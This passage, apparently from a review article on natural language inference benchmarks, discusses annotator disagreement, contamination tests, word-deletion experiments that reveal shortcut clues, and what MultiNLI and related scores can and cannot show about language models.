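Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong, and found that every one was open to interpretation. In one, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people who judged the pair for ChaosNLI.

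This suggests that few of the model's errors were plain failures of inference, but Madaan and colleagues did not examine a matching sample of correct answers for comparison, and they give an example of a correct answer that was just as debatable. The examples they print also come from ChaosNLI, whose MultiNLI pairs had all split the original annotators.

On those ChaosNLI pairs, the largest Llama model matched 64.0% of MultiNLI's old labels and 69.7% of the new majority labels. RoBERTa-large had matched the old labels more often than the new ones. The difference fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a network the labelling habits of a particular group of annotators, and that a prompted model has less opportunity to learn them.

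Larger models also came closer to predicting how people's votes divide, contrary to what the ChaosNLI study had found with earlier networks. All the models were still much further from the human votes than a second group of people was.

### Looking for the test items

Madaan and colleagues measured contamination by looking for sequences of eight tokens (words or word fragments) that a test item shares with a model's training text. They compared accuracy on the whole benchmark with accuracy on the items with little overlap. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the low-overlap items, but there was almost no difference.

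They could run this test only on two models that they had trained themselves, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, because the test requires access to the training text. The smaller model never did better than chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no above-chance score that contamination could have inflated. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the larger model, and it does not cover the Llama and Mistral models that produced the main results.

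*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, but found that checking the data for contamination was harder than expected. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used an existing search index of those data to look for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and more than 70% of the premises in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, which come from Wikipedia. A premise alone does not reveal the label, and they found only 1% to 4% of the hypotheses that were long enough to check.

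These searches look for test items, so they would miss a model that had learned from a benchmark's training set. The OLMo 3 results give some reason to suspect that this has happened. Without examples in the prompt, the OLMo 3 base models scored 89% on MultiNLI, while the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly. The two groups used different prompts and scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that OLMo 3's training data included NLI pairs rewritten as questions and answers.

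### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether models rely on clues, by deleting words that a reader would need. Without its nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". They then calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 percentage points above chance, an R of about 72%. The seven language models that answer directly kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7 kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI.

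Models might do this well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they have memorised the originals. To rule that out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the volunteers' labels matched the intended one.

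| Range across the models | MultiNLI's style | Without its known clues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

No model could have memorised these pairs, so memorisation is not needed to explain why all eight kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style ones when the nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept less of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. That deletion removes words such as "not" and "never", which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude the models had been using as shortcuts.

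The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Negation words appear in 39% of the contradictions written in MultiNLI's style and in none of those written without clues. If "not" makes a hypothesis false, deleting it removes the reason for the label as well as the clue, so a careful reader would also get the pair wrong. Similarly, "Two are running" contradicts "Nobody is running", so a model can sometimes draw a valid inference without the nouns.

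Hiding the premise is a cleaner test, because it leaves nothing to draw an inference from. Six of the models kept 17% to 39% of their advantage on MultiNLI in this condition, so they can predict some labels from the hypothesis alone. They kept 15% to 37% on Adversarial NLI, which was supposed to have fewer clues. Many of its hypotheses concern facts from Wikipedia, which a large language model may have learned in training.

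### Who still uses them?

Companies releasing new models rarely report NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found only one exception among the major releases up to 2024, a low score for GPT-3 on Adversarial NLI. More recent announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind feature tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, which covers software engineering, and FrontierMath, according to a list in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Companies probably leave out NLI partly because fine-tuned networks had already scored higher than individual annotators on MultiNLI, which left little progress to advertise. Programming and mathematics tests are also a better measure of how well a model does the work that customers want done.

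Researchers still use NLI data to study training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on nine mixtures of text and tested whether the mixtures that did best on a benchmark were still best after fine-tuning. For models with 240 million weights, the correlation between MultiNLI scores before and after fine-tuning was −0.34, and Fan and colleagues advise caution in using MultiNLI as an early guide. With only nine mixtures, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Madaan and colleagues' model with 8 billion weights still scored at chance level on MultiNLI after far more training, so the small models' scores before fine-tuning may have been mostly noise.

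Researchers still use HANS to test methods that remove shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS, little better than guessing. The proposed method raised the HANS score to 63.8%. These results are for a network from 2018, so they don't show how current language models perform.

Other projects apply the task to new subjects and languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models, including GPT-5, on medical pairs. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) used nine prompts to check whether results depended on the wording. In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025), Gemma-7B scored 17.0% in English, worse than random guessing. The scoring accepted only an exact match with the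 label, so the model may have lost marks for how it phrased its answers.

In many languages, the only NLI data is translated from English. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* instead built 173,460 Hebrew pairs from existing Hebrew datasets, for example by turning a question and its answer into a statement that the source passage entails. On a sample of 315 pairs, two annotators scored F-measures of 0.82 and 0.89 against the benchmark's labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 0.79 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.73.

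On the Hebrew benchmark, fine-tuning on translated pairs raised the scores of the three weakest of six language models by up to 0.19, but lowered those of the three strongest by between 0.26 and 0.29. Most of the losses were on neutral pairs. The researchers link these losses to unnatural wording and foreign content in translated text. Different labelling conventions could also be responsible, as they probably were when the SNLI-trained LSTM mislabelled SICK's neutral pairs.

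### What a score can support

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study traits they can't observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to language models and argues that benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of an ability. Contamination, wrong labels and small changes in wording can affect a score even when the ability stays the same.

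Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate, since the flaws of individual tests tend to average out. This works only if the flaws are independent. SNLI and MultiNLI share a collection procedure that left similar clues in both, so averaging their scores would preserve the bias.

Kearns also found that the general ability standard statistical models extract from many benchmark results often reflects little more than model size. This weakens one of Madaan and colleagues' arguments for keeping NLI benchmarks, that the benchmarks separate large models from small ones. Larger models do better on most tests, so this separation does not show that a test measures inference in particular.

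MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI should rank models in a similar order if they measure the same ability. For the eight models in the 2026 table, the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and answer preferences distort some of the scores, but the result is still a reason not to treat either benchmark as a general measure of inference.

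A high MultiNLI score is evidence that a model can reproduce the labels MultiNLI's annotators chose. It does not show how the model does so, because a model that draws inferences and one that also exploits clues can get the same score. A low score does not prove that a model cannot draw inferences. Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MultiNLI but 93.9% on the new pairs without the known clues. Those pairs were easier, partly because the researchers had removed any on which people disagreed with the intended label, but the higher score is still good evidence that the model can draw simple inferences.

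A model that already knows the answer can ignore the premise, even when the wording contains no clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions with supporting passages. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording revealed little. Yet without the passages, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premises. To test whether a model uses a premise, researchers therefore need premises containing facts that the model could not have learned in training.
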